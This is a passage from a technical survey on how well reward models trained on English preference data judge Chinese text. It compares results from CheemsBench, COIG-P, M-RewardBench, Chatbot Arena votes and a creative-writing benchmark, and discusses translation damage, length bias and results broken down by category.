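Filtering with the reward model trained on human labels helped more and brought the machine-labelled data within two points of the human-labelled data. Adding these machine labels to the human ones raised the CheemsBench score by less than a point. People therefore had to judge only a small part of the data.

The project also gives some idea of the labour involved. An annotator completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. At five comparisons per prompt, a single pass over the 3,260 prompts would take roughly 400 working days, or about three weeks for a team of 29. Labelling all 27,861 prompts by hand would take about 3,500 working days. Double labelling and review add to both figures. A large company can easily afford the smaller job, but it would be a major expense for a small research group.

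The reward model trained on the human-labelled part also judged English well. Although it was trained only on Chinese preference pairs, it scored 89.7% on RewardBench, close to the English-trained ArmoRM's 90.4%. This is some evidence against the view that Chinese and English readers want very different things, but RewardBench mostly compares good answers with plainly faulty ones, on which readers of both languages should agree. The base model was also already a chat model and may have learned English preferences earlier.

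### Chinese preferences or one team's rules

CheemsRM had an advantage on CheemsBench because its training data shared the benchmark's labelling procedure, its source of user prompts and most of its chatbots. A reward model could score highly by learning the annotators' guidelines, or by recognising the style of the chatbots they usually favoured, without predicting other Chinese readers' preferences any better.

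Familiar prompts are unlikely to be the main reason for CheemsRM's lead over Skywork v0.2. CheemsPreference drew its prompts mainly from users, but the lead was just as large on the public prompts. The unfiltered GPT-4o labels also covered similar prompts and the same chatbots' answers, yet they brought no clear gain over UltraFeedback, so familiar material isn't enough without the human labels.

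It is harder to say what the human labels added. GPT-4o was given written criteria for each type of task and an instruction to judge from a Chinese perspective, so it was not applying English standards by default. The annotators may have known better what Chinese readers like, checked facts more carefully, or followed their own team's guidelines more closely than GPT-4o could. Wen and colleagues report that CheemsBench scores predict how well public reward models do in best-of-32 selection, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

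In a further experiment, another group of Chinese readers could judge the same answers without these guidelines. If CheemsRM kept its lead, it would have learned something more general than one team's rules. The original team could also label several thousand English prompts by the same procedure and train a reward model on them. If that model came close to CheemsRM on CheemsBench, careful human labelling would matter more than the language of the text. For now, the study gives strong evidence for using human labels but weaker evidence for collecting them in Chinese.

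### Chinese data without human labels

*COIG-P* agrees that Chinese needs its own preference data but considers human labelling too expensive and inconsistent at scale. Its dataset starts with 92,784 Chinese questions, many from Chinese question-and-answer sites and some translated from English. Fifteen language models wrote answers, and eight of them also scored the answers. The dataset keeps only pairs of answers whose scores differ by a large enough margin, about a million in all. Two postgraduates checked a sample of 240 pairs, and 90.8% passed.

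The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on half of the pairs to make CRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model. To test it, they built CRBench, a set of 1,040 pairs taken from COIG-P. CRM scored 69.7%, ahead of the English-trained RM-Mistral-7B (65.9%), Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (55.7%) and ArmoRM (44.1%). Two generative judges, GPT-4o (86.7%) and Claude 3.5 (74.1%), scored higher than CRM.

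CRM's 3.8-point lead over RM-Mistral-7B is small for a model trained on half a million pairs from the same source as the test. The lead also depends on the mix of questions, because logic and mathematics make up 62% of CRBench. RM-Mistral-7B was better on chat (86.8% against 79.1%) and role-play (53.8% against 43.8%). If all six categories counted equally, CRM's lead would shrink to 1.9 points.

CRBench is also weak evidence of Chinese readers' preferences. Language models first picked the better answer in every pair. Three postgraduates then kept only the pairs where they agreed with that choice, so the benchmark contains no cases where people preferred the other answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the eight models that had scored the answers, which may have helped them on the test.

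Skywork's 27B model scored about 75% on CheemsBench but 55.7% here, and ArmoRM fell from around 70% to well below chance. An English-trained reward model therefore doesn't have one fixed accuracy in Chinese. Its score depends heavily on who chose the preferred answers and how they chose them.

*COIG-P* also trained a chatbot directly on the new data with DPO and compared it with versions trained on older Chinese datasets. GPT-4o rated their answers on AlignBench, a Chinese test scored from 0 to 10. The chatbot scored 4.96 before this training. COIG-P raised the score to 5.37 or 5.47 (the paper gives both figures), and ZAKE raised it to 5.11. The other four datasets lowered it, Huozi and Zhihu to 4.75, the Chinese HH-RLHF data to 3.79 and CVALUES to 3.54.

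These results are consistent with Wen and colleagues' low opinion of earlier Chinese data. They don't show that Chinese data works better than English data, because the comparison included no English dataset. GPT-4o, which judged the comparison, had also helped to label COIG-P.

### Adding Chinese to a multilingual mix

Anugraha and colleagues trained their mR3 judges on data in 72 languages, including Chinese. The judges learned to imitate reasoning written by a larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B. R3, an earlier family of generative judges by some of the same researchers, was trained only on English. It did well in English but fell behind on multilingual tests.

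The Chinese results are less clear. The table shows accuracy on one of M-RewardBench's two Chinese versions and on the original English RewardBench. The Qwen3 columns show the base models' scores without extra training as judges.

| Model size | Chinese: Qwen3 | Chinese: R3 | Chinese: mR3 | English: Qwen3 | English: R3 | English: mR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 84.8 | 85.1 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
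| 8B | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| 14B | 88.6 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

In Chinese, mR3 beat R3 at all three model sizes, by 2.3, 2.0 and 1.1 points. R3's English training hardly improved the base models in Chinese, and made them slightly worse at 8B and 14B.

At 4B and 8B, however, mR3's lead over R3 was nearly as large in English as in Chinese. Multilingual data shouldn't help so much in English if its main benefit is knowledge of other languages. The amount of data is a simpler explanation, since mR3 had 100,000 training examples, while R3 had 14,000 at these sizes and 4,000 at 14B. Only the 14B models show the pattern expected from a language effect, with mR3 ahead in Chinese and level in English, but that Chinese lead is about the size of the sampling error.

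Two other tests also show no consistent gain. On the Chinese part of INCLUDE, which covers regional and cultural knowledge, R3 led by about two points at all three model sizes. On Chinese mathematics problems, mR3 led by 1.4 points at 4B and 2.0 at 8B, and the two tied at 14B.

Anugraha and colleagues also tested two 49-billion-parameter judges from Nvidia, whose results are better evidence for including other languages. One was trained on 22,400 English examples and the other on 40,500 examples in 13 languages. They scored similarly in English, at 88.7% and 89.6% respectively. On the two Chinese versions of M-RewardBench, the English-only judge scored 83.8% and 81.7%, and the multilingual judge scored 88.9% and 86.3%.

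The English-only judge scored above 86% in every other language on the benchmark, so its weakness was specific to Chinese. Both judges derive from Llama models, which Wen and colleagues suspect were trained on too little Chinese text. Non-English training data may matter most when the base model's Chinese is weak. However, the test items were again translations, so the gain doesn't show closer agreement with Chinese readers.

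## How much accuracy carries over from English to Chinese

To find out how much accuracy a reward model loses between English and Chinese, researchers have to test the same model in both languages. Hong and colleagues tested all the reward models they trained, and four public models, on both the original RewardBench and their translations of it.

### The drop on a translated test

The table gives their results in per cent. The top three rows are the reward models they trained on English pairs, named after their base models. ArmoRM and OffsetBias are public reward models built on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last two rows are generative judges.

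| Model | English | Chinese | Change | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.0 | 70.2 | −19.8 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 72.2 | −14.6 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.9 | 70.7 | −19.2 | 52 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 69.6 | −20.8 | 49 |
| OffsetBias | 89.4 | 73.1 | −16.3 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.1 | −14.6 | 60 |
| Self-Taught-Llama-70B | 90.0 | 74.1 | −15.9 | 60 |

The last column corrects for guessing, which gives 50% accuracy, by counting only the margin above 50. The Llama model's margin is 40.0 points in English and 20.2 in Chinese, so it keeps about half of its margin, (70.2 − 50)/(90.0 − 50) ≈ 0.5. It performs as if it ranked 80% of the English pairs and 40% of the Chinese pairs reliably and guessed on the rest. The sampling error on each share is about three points.

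All seven models scored lower in Chinese than in Spanish, Italian or Korean, although the gap between Korean and Chinese was at most 3.1 points. Even in Spanish, the English-trained Llama model scored 10.7 points lower than in English, so a good part of the drop in Chinese isn't specific to Chinese.

Reward models that Hong and colleagues trained on translated Chinese pairs also did far better in English than in Chinese. The Llama version scored 81.0% in English and 65.6% in Chinese, the smaller Qwen 81.7% and 69.4%, and the larger Qwen 83.5% and 69.6%. In Chinese they kept 50%, 61% and 59% of their margins over chance, about the same as the English-trained versions at 3B and somewhat more at 7B.

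The language of the preference pairs therefore explains little of the drop on this test. The drop may instead have occurred because the base models are worse at judging Chinese, or because translation damaged the Chinese pairs so badly that no reward model could do well on them.

### A second translation of the same benchmark

M-RewardBench helps separate these explanations, because Gureja and colleagues made their own Chinese version of RewardBench. It has the same 2,869 pairs in each of its 23 languages. The full results table lists 23 models of three types: reward models with an output layer, generative judges, and chatbots trained with DPO, whose own probabilities serve as scores.

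Every model scored lower on the 23-language average than in English. The generative judges lost 3 points on average and at most 6. The other two types lost more than 8 on average, and up to 13.

The table shows some of the scores for Chinese, in per cent. The paper doesn't give each model's overall English score in a table, so the Chinese scores are compared here with each model's average over all 23 languages.

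| Model | Type | Chinese | 23-language average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | generative judge | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | generative judge | 79.8 | 81.1 |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | output layer | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | generative judge | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | output layer | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO chatbot | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | output layer | 68.3 | 67.3 |
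| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | output layer | 65.7 | 66.9 |

The 23 models average 68.1% accuracy in Chinese and 67.8% across all languages, so Chinese is about average in difficulty on this benchmark. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Hong and colleagues, where all seven models in the first table did worst in Chinese.

GPT-4o took both tests, so its scores allow a direct comparison.

| Language | Hong and colleagues | Gureja and colleagues | Difference |
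|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.4 | 81.9 | 1.5 |
| Italian | 78.6 | 81.3 | 2.7 |
| Korean | 75.2 | 79.2 | 4.0 |
| Chinese | 72.1 | 79.8 | 7.7 |

The two versions give similar results in Spanish but very different results in Chinese. Relative to its English score of 86.7%, GPT-4o keeps 60% of its margin on one Chinese version and 81% on the other.

Several things besides translation quality could contribute to the difference. Gureja and colleagues dropped 116 pairs that translate badly, but that is only 4% of the benchmark and unlikely to explain most of the difference. They also weight scores by the number of prompts, whereas Hong and colleagues average the four categories equally. Finally, they told GPT-4o the language of the question and the language the answers should use, which may have helped it.

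A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still make different choices in them. The English-trained Llama model's accuracy fell from 90.0% in English to 70.2% in Chinese, so it must have changed its choice on at least 19.8% of the pairs. That share would be 39.8% if every pair the model got wrong in English came out right in Chinese.

Gureja and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when a model makes the same choices in two languages and 0 when its choices agree no more often than chance. No model reached 1. Llama 3 70B was more consistent than Gemma 2 9B despite being less accurate overall, so a developer can't infer consistency from the average score.

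### How much translation error could explain

Bad translation can lower accuracy in two ways. It can garble a pair so badly that neither answer is clearly better, so the reward model can only guess. If this happens to a fraction q of the pairs, the model keeps 1 − q of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing, even if it reads Chinese perfectly. Translation can also make the worse answer the better one while the label stays the same. Each of these pairs lowers accuracy twice as much, so if they make up a fraction q of the pairs, the model keeps 1 − 2q of its margin.

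GPT-4o's margin on the harsher Chinese version is 22.1 points, about 74% of its 29.8-point margin on the other. For translation alone to explain the gap, about 26% more of the harsher version's pairs would have to be garbled, or 13% more reversed. That would be a lot of bad translation, so the differences in prompting and averaging probably contribute too.

Gureja and colleagues also compared two translators. Reward models scored 1 to 3 points higher when the test was translated with Google Translate instead of NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, so a model's score in a language depends partly on the translation software. Those figures combine all the languages, and the effect in Chinese alone could be larger or smaller.

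The team had native speakers check whether the English labels still held after translation. Before the team filtered and corrected the data, Spanish speakers agreed with the labels on 80.0% of the pairs they saw, Hindi speakers on 84.1% and Indonesian speakers on 86.7%. Afterwards, agreement was between 94% and 98%. Most disagreements arose when a request was dangerous and annotators preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. The team discussed these cases with them, so the later figures are not fully independent, but they suggest that translation seldom reverses which answer is better, at least in those three languages.

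A high score can also show that translation didn't badly damage a test. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the English-trained model, scored 91.1% on the Chinese part of M-RewardBench. If translation had made a fifth of the pairs impossible to tell apart, even a perfect judge would have to guess on those and would average only 90%. The share of pairs damaged this badly must therefore be less than a fifth, unless the model's guesses were very lucky.

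Compared with the 93.8% that Skywork's model scored on the original RewardBench, the same score is a drop of less than three points, and the model kept 94% of its margin. The English-trained R3 judges tested by Anugraha and colleagues in 2025 kept 93% or 94% on one of the benchmark's two Chinese versions, and Nvidia's English-only judge kept between 82% and 87%. These results are much better than the 49% to 60% in the first table. The models differ as well as the translations, and Skywork's is far larger than those Hong and colleagues trained, but GPT-4o's scores suggest that a good part of the gap comes from the test.

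Even if many pairs in Hong and colleagues' Chinese test set are damaged, their comparison of English and translated training data still broadly holds. Random damage pulls every reward model's score towards 50%, which shrinks the differences between models but doesn't normally reverse them. The drops in accuracy they report from English to Chinese are less trustworthy, because the damage would affect only the Chinese scores.

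One part of M-RewardBench uses human ratings instead of machine-translated labels. The reward model picks the better of two translations, which human translators had rated from 1 to 6. Each easy pair contains the best and worst of five translations, and each hard pair contains two of the remaining three. There are 100 easy and 100 hard pairs for translation from English into Chinese, and the same for German. On the easy Chinese pairs, Eurus-RM-7B scored 96% and URM-Llama-3.1-8B scored 94%. On the hard Chinese pairs, they scored 82% and 74%, compared with 61% and 60% on the hard German pairs.

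Both reward models can evidently tell good Chinese sentences from poor ones. The German pairs may have been closer in quality, so the higher Chinese scores don't mean the models are better at judging Chinese. Judging a translation is also a narrow task, because the English source largely determines what the Chinese should say.

### The fall from RewardBench to CheemsBench

English-trained models seem to lose a lot of accuracy on native Chinese pairs. Most of those that Wen and colleagues tested scored around 90% on RewardBench and between 68% and 75% on CheemsBench. OffsetBias, for example, scored 89.4% on RewardBench, but 73.4% on CheemsBench's public prompts and 68.9% on its user prompts. Its score on the translated test was similar, at 73.1%.

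This agreement doesn't confirm the translated result, because CheemsBench also differs from RewardBench in its questions, answers and judges.

The size of the drop from English to Chinese can be misleading when comparing models. RM-Mistral-7B scored 80.4% on RewardBench, against 93.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. On CheemsBench, both scored 72.1% on public prompts, and they scored 70.0% and 70.1% respectively on user prompts. By the calculation above, RM-Mistral-7B kept 73% and 66% of its English margin, while Skywork's model kept 51% and 47%. Skywork's model lost more only because its English score was higher, and a developer would get about equally good Chinese judgements from either one.

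A high RewardBench score may partly reflect training data that happens to suit RewardBench, and that advantage can disappear on any other test, even one in English. Gureja and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.92 between models' English scores and their averages across 23 languages, but their multilingual test is based on RewardBench, and their models ranged from very weak to very strong. English scores can help a developer rule out weak models, but they are much less useful for predicting which of the leading models will judge native Chinese text best.

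### Votes on English and Chinese prompts

A fairer comparison needs native pairs in both languages from the same source. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides these in a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. PPE has 16,038 of these comparisons between 20 chatbots, including 8,842 on English prompts and 1,823 on Chinese prompts. Ties don't count towards accuracy.

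The English and Chinese votes come from the same website, with the same chatbots and voting rules, and none of the text was translated. The match isn't perfect, because people who write in Chinese may ask about different things or ask harder questions, but this comparison removes several of the differences between RewardBench and CheemsBench.

Accuracy on PPE is low in every language. Each vote comes from a single user, often choosing between two good answers, and another user might well have chosen differently. ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench but 60.9% on PPE's English prompts. Both sets of prompts are in English, so a change of test alone can produce a drop of 29.5 points, which is more than ArmoRM lost between RewardBench and either part of CheemsBench.

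The table compares the two languages on PPE, in per cent.

| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 67.8 | 65.4 | −2.4 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 65.5 | 66.4 | +0.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 57.2 | −5.7 |
| ArmoRM | 60.9 | 56.6 | −4.3 |
| OffsetBias | 59.1 | 57.5 | −1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 55.2 | 59.2 | +4.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61.0 | 63.9 | +2.9 |
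| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 59.3 | 64.6 | +5.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 56.2 | 60.1 | +3.9 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 61.3 | 56.6 | −4.7 |

Frick and colleagues tested 13 reward models, which averaged 60.5% accuracy in both English and Chinese. The three InternLM2 models, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored higher in Chinese than in English. The other ten fell slightly, from an average of 61.0% to 59.7%. This drop is much smaller than the 15 to 21 points lost on the first translated test, but even one point matters when accuracy is this close to the 50% expected by chance. The ten models kept about 89% of their combined margin above chance.

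The individual results vary much more. ArmoRM kept 61% of its margin and Skywork's 8B model 56%, while OffsetBias kept 83%. Each of these shares could be off by more than ten points, because the margins are small and there are fewer than 2,000 Chinese votes. Skywork's 27B model scored higher in Chinese than in English, but its English score was the lowest of all 13, so it had little margin to lose.

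If the same proportion of votes is random in English and Chinese, the noise shrinks both margins by the same factor. That factor cancels when one margin is divided by the other, so the shares stay the same. The proportions seem similar. An ensemble of language-model judges, among the most accurate entries on PPE, scored 68.2% in English and 66.2% in Chinese with one set of instructions, and 67.6% and 67.9% with another.

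In Chinese, GPT-4o kept 86% of its margin on PPE with one set of instructions and 81% with another. It also kept 81% on M-RewardBench, but only 60% on the translated test by Hong and colleagues. The results from PPE, which uses native votes, and M-RewardBench, which is translated, are fairly close. This supports the suspicion that the test by Hong and colleagues overstates the loss, at least for GPT-4o.

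ArmoRM kept only about half its margin on the translated test and 61% on PPE, so its weakness in Chinese is probably real. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots and compared the result with the voters' ranking. ArmoRM's rank correlation with the voters was 0.90 on English prompts and 0.59 on Chinese ones. The Chinese ranking is based on fewer votes, but GPT-4o's correlation stayed above 0.9 in both languages, so the smaller sample can't be the main reason for the drop.

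### Length and the Chinese votes

The last row of the table suggests one reason why some reward models do worse in Chinese. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 61.3% of the English votes but only 56.6% of the Chinese ones, so Arena users who write in Chinese may care less about length.

A reward model that learned from English pairs to favour long answers would lose accuracy in Chinese even if it understood every sentence. Skywork's 8B model and ArmoRM each lost about as much accuracy as the length rule did. They may rely on length, but other habits of English voters may also transfer badly to Chinese. Comparing accuracy in the two languages on only pairs of roughly equal length could test this. Frick and colleagues grouped pairs in which the shorter answer won, but only for all languages together.

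Eight of the 13 reward models, including ArmoRM, did worse on English prompts than the length rule, which always picks the longer answer. On Chinese prompts only one did, a small model called Starling-RM-7B-Alpha. By this standard most of the reward models were more useful in Chinese, where length is a weaker predictor of the preferred answer.

### InternLM2 on two native tests

On average, the InternLM2 models scored 4.0 points higher in Chinese than in English, while the other ten models scored 1.2 points lower. Chinese preference data might explain this difference of about five points. Their developer's interest in Chinese makes it likely that the InternLM2 models were trained on such data, but Frick and colleagues don't describe the training. The InternLM2 base models may also have been trained on more Chinese text than the others, which could produce the same gain without any Chinese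 preference pairs.

On CheemsBench, however, this advantage is absent. The table shows accuracy in per cent on all three sets of native Chinese pairs.

| Reward model | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, user prompts | PPE, Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.4 | 74.8 | 59.2 |
| OffsetBias | 73.4 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| ArmoRM | 71.5 | 67.7 | 56.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 71.4 | 65.2 | 64.6 |

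InternLM2-20B is eight points ahead of ArmoRM on the Arena votes, but level with it on CheemsBench's public prompts and behind on the user prompts. The other three models rank in the same order on every test. Sampling error can't explain a reversal this large.

The difference may come from the judges. CheemsBench's professional annotators had written guidelines, while Arena users ask their own questions and vote however they like. InternLM2-20B may have learned more about what casual users enjoy than about what careful graders reward. The answers also differ, because CheemsBench includes some from chatbots that struggle with Chinese, whereas Frick and colleagues chose 20 popular chatbots that performed well on the Arena. A reward model could be good at rejecting broken Chinese but poor at choosing between two fluent answers, or the reverse.

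A developer choosing among the four models in the table would pick Skywork's 27B model based on CheemsBench but InternLM2-20B based on the Arena votes. Asking a sample of Arena users to judge the CheemsBench answers would show whether the results differ because different people judged them or because the texts differ.

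## Which judgements get worse in Chinese

How much accuracy an English-trained reward model loses in Chinese depends on the kind of question. Hong and colleagues trained three reward models on English pairs and tested them on RewardBench and on their Chinese translation of it. The table splits their results into the benchmark's four categories. All figures are percentages.

| Category | Llama-3.2-3B, English | Llama-3.2-3B, Chinese | Qwen2.5-3B, English | Qwen2.5-3B, Chinese | Qwen2.5-7B, English | Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese |
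|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92.5 | 54.7 | 89.1 | 58.7 | 91.3 | 55.0 |
| Chat Hard | 81.8 | 64.0 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 81.6 | 66.2 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 82.6 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Reasoning | 95.5 | 79.3 | 95.4 | 78.2 | 96.5 | 75.8 |

Safety scores fall least, by 3 to 8 points. Chat scores fall by 30 to 38 points, which accounts for about half of each model's total loss. The sampling error on a Chat score is about 2.6 points, so scores of 54.7% and 55.0% are barely distinguishable from guessing. These low scores are odd because Chat is meant to be the easy category, yet in Chinese all three models did better on the trick questions in Chat Hard than on Chat.

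ArmoRM, the public reward model, fell from 96.9% to 60.6% on Chat. This evidence is only partly independent because ArmoRM labelled more than half of the pairs from which Hong and colleagues drew their training data.

Comparing the translations shows which losses are specific to Chinese. These are the scores of the English-trained Llama model in all five languages.

| Category | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
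|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92.5 | 86.3 | 83.0 | 69.8 | 54.7 |
| Chat Hard | 81.8 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.5 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 79.3 |

Only Chat scores are much lower in Chinese than in the other languages. Reasoning scores are higher in Chinese than in the other three translations, and this is also true for both Qwen models. All three models average lower in Chinese than in Korean overall, but higher when Chat is excluded.

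### A reversal inside the average

Hong and colleagues' main finding was that a reward model trained on English preference pairs judges Chinese text better than one trained on Chinese translations of the same pairs. The results look quite different when broken down by category. The table shows how many points higher or lower the English-trained model scores than the translation-trained model in each category of the Chinese test.

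| Category | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −14.0 | −11.1 | −12.9 |
| Chat Hard | +4.1 | +3.1 | +4.6 |
| Safety | +1.4 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Reasoning | +26.7 | +16.9 | +11.7 |
| Average | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 |

English training leads overall because of mathematics and code. Without the Reasoning category, the models trained on translated data would lead by 2 to 3 points. If every pair counted equally instead of every category, Reasoning would make up almost half the benchmark and English training would lead by roughly 5 to 12 points. The same experiment could therefore favour English training for a coding assistant and translated data for a companion chatbot.

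Reward models trained on Spanish, Italian or Korean pairs also beat the English-trained ones on Chinese Chat, with every base model, so the advantage doesn't come from having seen Chinese text in training. The larger Qwen trained on Korean has the highest Chinese Chat score, 73.5%. The four better training sets are all machine translations.

### Why chat suffers most

Bad translation of the test could explain part of the drop. Even the models trained on Chinese pairs scored no better on Chinese Chat than on Korean Chat, and the larger Qwen scored 8 points worse, which suggests that something is wrong with the Chinese items. But faulty items can't explain the whole drop, because the Korean-trained Qwen scored 18.5 points higher than the English-trained one on the same pairs.

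A more elaborate version of this explanation fits the scores better, though it is conjecture. A thorough answer gives a translator more text to garble or cut short, so translation may often damage the preferred answer more than the rejected one. A reward model trained on clean English would score the damaged answer lower, but one trained on machine translations in which damaged answers were labelled as preferred may have learned to ignore the damage. Hong and colleagues don't mention having Chinese speakers check the Chinese pairs, which would be the simplest way to test this.

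M-RewardBench, the separate translation by Gureja and colleagues, provides a partial check. It reports the percentage-point change in each category from English to the average of 23 languages for the ten best models, some of which appear here.

| Model | Type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | generative judge | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | generative judge | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
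| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | output layer | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | output layer | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO chatbot | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |
| Average of all ten | | −6.2 | −5.6 | −6.0 | −2.3 |

The seven generative judges lost less than 2 points on Chat on average, while the three models that produce a score lost 17. All ten read the same translations, so if translation had ruined the Chat pairs, the generative judges would have lost many points too. The weakness must therefore lie largely in the scoring models. In ordinary chat, more than in other categories, a trained score seems to depend on features of English text that don't carry over to another language. Those features are unknown, but they could be stock phrases, formatting or a certain tone.

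The paper gives no Chinese score for M-RewardBench's Chat category, so it doesn't establish that accuracy there falls sharply in Chinese. URM's overall Chinese score of 79.0% is above its 23-language average, but that doesn't rule out a large drop in Chat. Chat makes up only about a tenth of the benchmark's pairs, so a Chat score 20 points lower would reduce an overall score weighted by the number of pairs by only about 2 points.

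Two other explanations for the drop in Hong and colleagues' test, Chinese users' taste and the reward models' preference for length, are less convincing. The translated pairs keep their English labels, so Chinese taste doesn't affect which answer counts as better, even though Chinese users of Chatbot Arena seem to care less about length than English users. The longer answer also normally stays longer in translation, so a preference for length should help or hurt about as much in Chinese as in English, unless the translator cut the long answers short.

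Tokenisation, the splitting of text into pieces, does not seem to explain the drop in Chat scores. It could matter because a tokeniser designed mainly for English breaks Chinese into awkward fragments, and Wen and colleagues mention Llama's token vocabulary as a possible reason why Llama chatbots sometimes write garbled Chinese. But the Qwen models, whose developer is Chinese, lost almost as much on Chat as Llama did. Scores held on the Safety questions, which are also in ordinary Chinese prose. The Llama model trained on translated Chinese used the same tokeniser and scored 14 points higher on Chat.

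Safety may have held up because two of Hong and colleagues' five English training collections are about harmful requests. Refusals are also easy to recognise because they are formulaic in any language, and a Chinese one is likely to open with 抱歉 ("sorry"). The model still has to take the question into account, because the benchmark penalises refusing a harmless one. Safety doesn't always transfer well, though. On M-RewardBench, where the models had other training, it fell by about as much as Chat on average, and by more than 11 points for two of the ten models.

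### Why reasoning depends on the translation

The English-trained models lost 16 to 21 points on Reasoning in Chinese, but they lost about as much or more in Spanish and Italian, so a poor grasp of Chinese can't explain the drop. About two-thirds of the category is programming, and whether a Python function is correct doesn't depend on the language of the question.

Damage to the code and formulas is a more likely cause. Many programming pairs differ only by a bug, which can be a single character. A translator that renames a variable, drops an indent or translates a keyword can easily damage the code more than the bug does. On M-RewardBench, which was translated with Google Translate, Reasoning fell least of all the categories, by 2.3 points on average. The two tests used different models, but the contrast suggests that much of the loss in Hong and colleagues' test comes from their translation.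 Translating only the prose and comments, and leaving the code unchanged, could test this.

It is harder to explain why the translated-data models did so much worse than the English-trained ones. The translated-data models' English scores are evidence against bad translation as the main cause, though it could have spoiled their training pairs and kept them from learning what good reasoning looks like.

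| Trained on translated Chinese pairs | Reasoning, English test | Reasoning, Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8 | 64.1 |

The Chinese-trained models judged mathematics and code fairly well in English, scoring within 6 to 9 points of the English-trained models, but failed in Chinese. They may have learned from damaged Chinese examples to overlook small errors in Chinese code while still judging English code more strictly, though this is a guess. Hong and colleagues instead interpret the reasoning results as evidence that English training preserves more of the base model's existing knowledge.

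The experiment shows that putting mathematics and code through a translator is a bad way to make Chinese training data. It does not show that English is better for reasoning, since Chinese programmers judging Chinese answers with intact code would produce very different preference pairs.

### Results by task on CheemsBench

CheemsBench relies much less on translation, because chatbots wrote the answers in Chinese and Chinese speakers judged them. However, some of its prompts from public datasets are coding and mathematics problems translated from English. Wen and colleagues compared the leading public reward models on different types of task. On prompts from public datasets, the models did well on reasoning but poorly on the other types. On prompts from real users, they did best on reasoning and complex instructions (requests with several requirements) and worst on understanding tasks.

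Wen and colleagues conclude that reward models judge more accurately when a question has a fairly definite answer. This fits the small loss on Reasoning in M-RewardBench. Gureja and colleagues also found that when generative judges made different choices in English and Indonesian, most of the changes were in Chat, with fewer in Reasoning and Safety, where the right answer is easier to verify.

But CheemsBench doesn't include an English test. Understanding tasks may be hard to judge in any language, so a low Chinese score alone doesn't show that reward models judge them worse in Chinese than in English. The same caution applies even more to matters of taste, for which one study has tested both languages.

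### Creative writing in English and Chinese

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts, from fiction and poetry to advertising copy. To measure taste alone, the team removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, and avoided pairs whose texts differed greatly in length.

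Two writing instructors sketched the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. The Chinese prompts parallel the English ones but follow Chinese genre conventions. Twenty language models wrote five texts for each prompt. Annotators rated the texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. Four people fluent in English rated the English texts, and seven native Mandarin speakers rated the Chinese texts. The test included a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

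The abstract reports a mean accuracy of 52.7% for standard reward models and an accuracy of 81.8% for models that write out their reasoning first. The 81.8% figure is misleading because it is a single model's score in English. The three models that reason first average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | output layer | 62.6 | 55.6 | −7.0 |
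| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | output layer | 53.1 | 52.0 | −1.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | output layer | 46.8 | 51.2 | +4.4 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | output layer | 46.8 | 53.5 | +6.7 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasons first | 56.8 | 50.3 | −6.5 |
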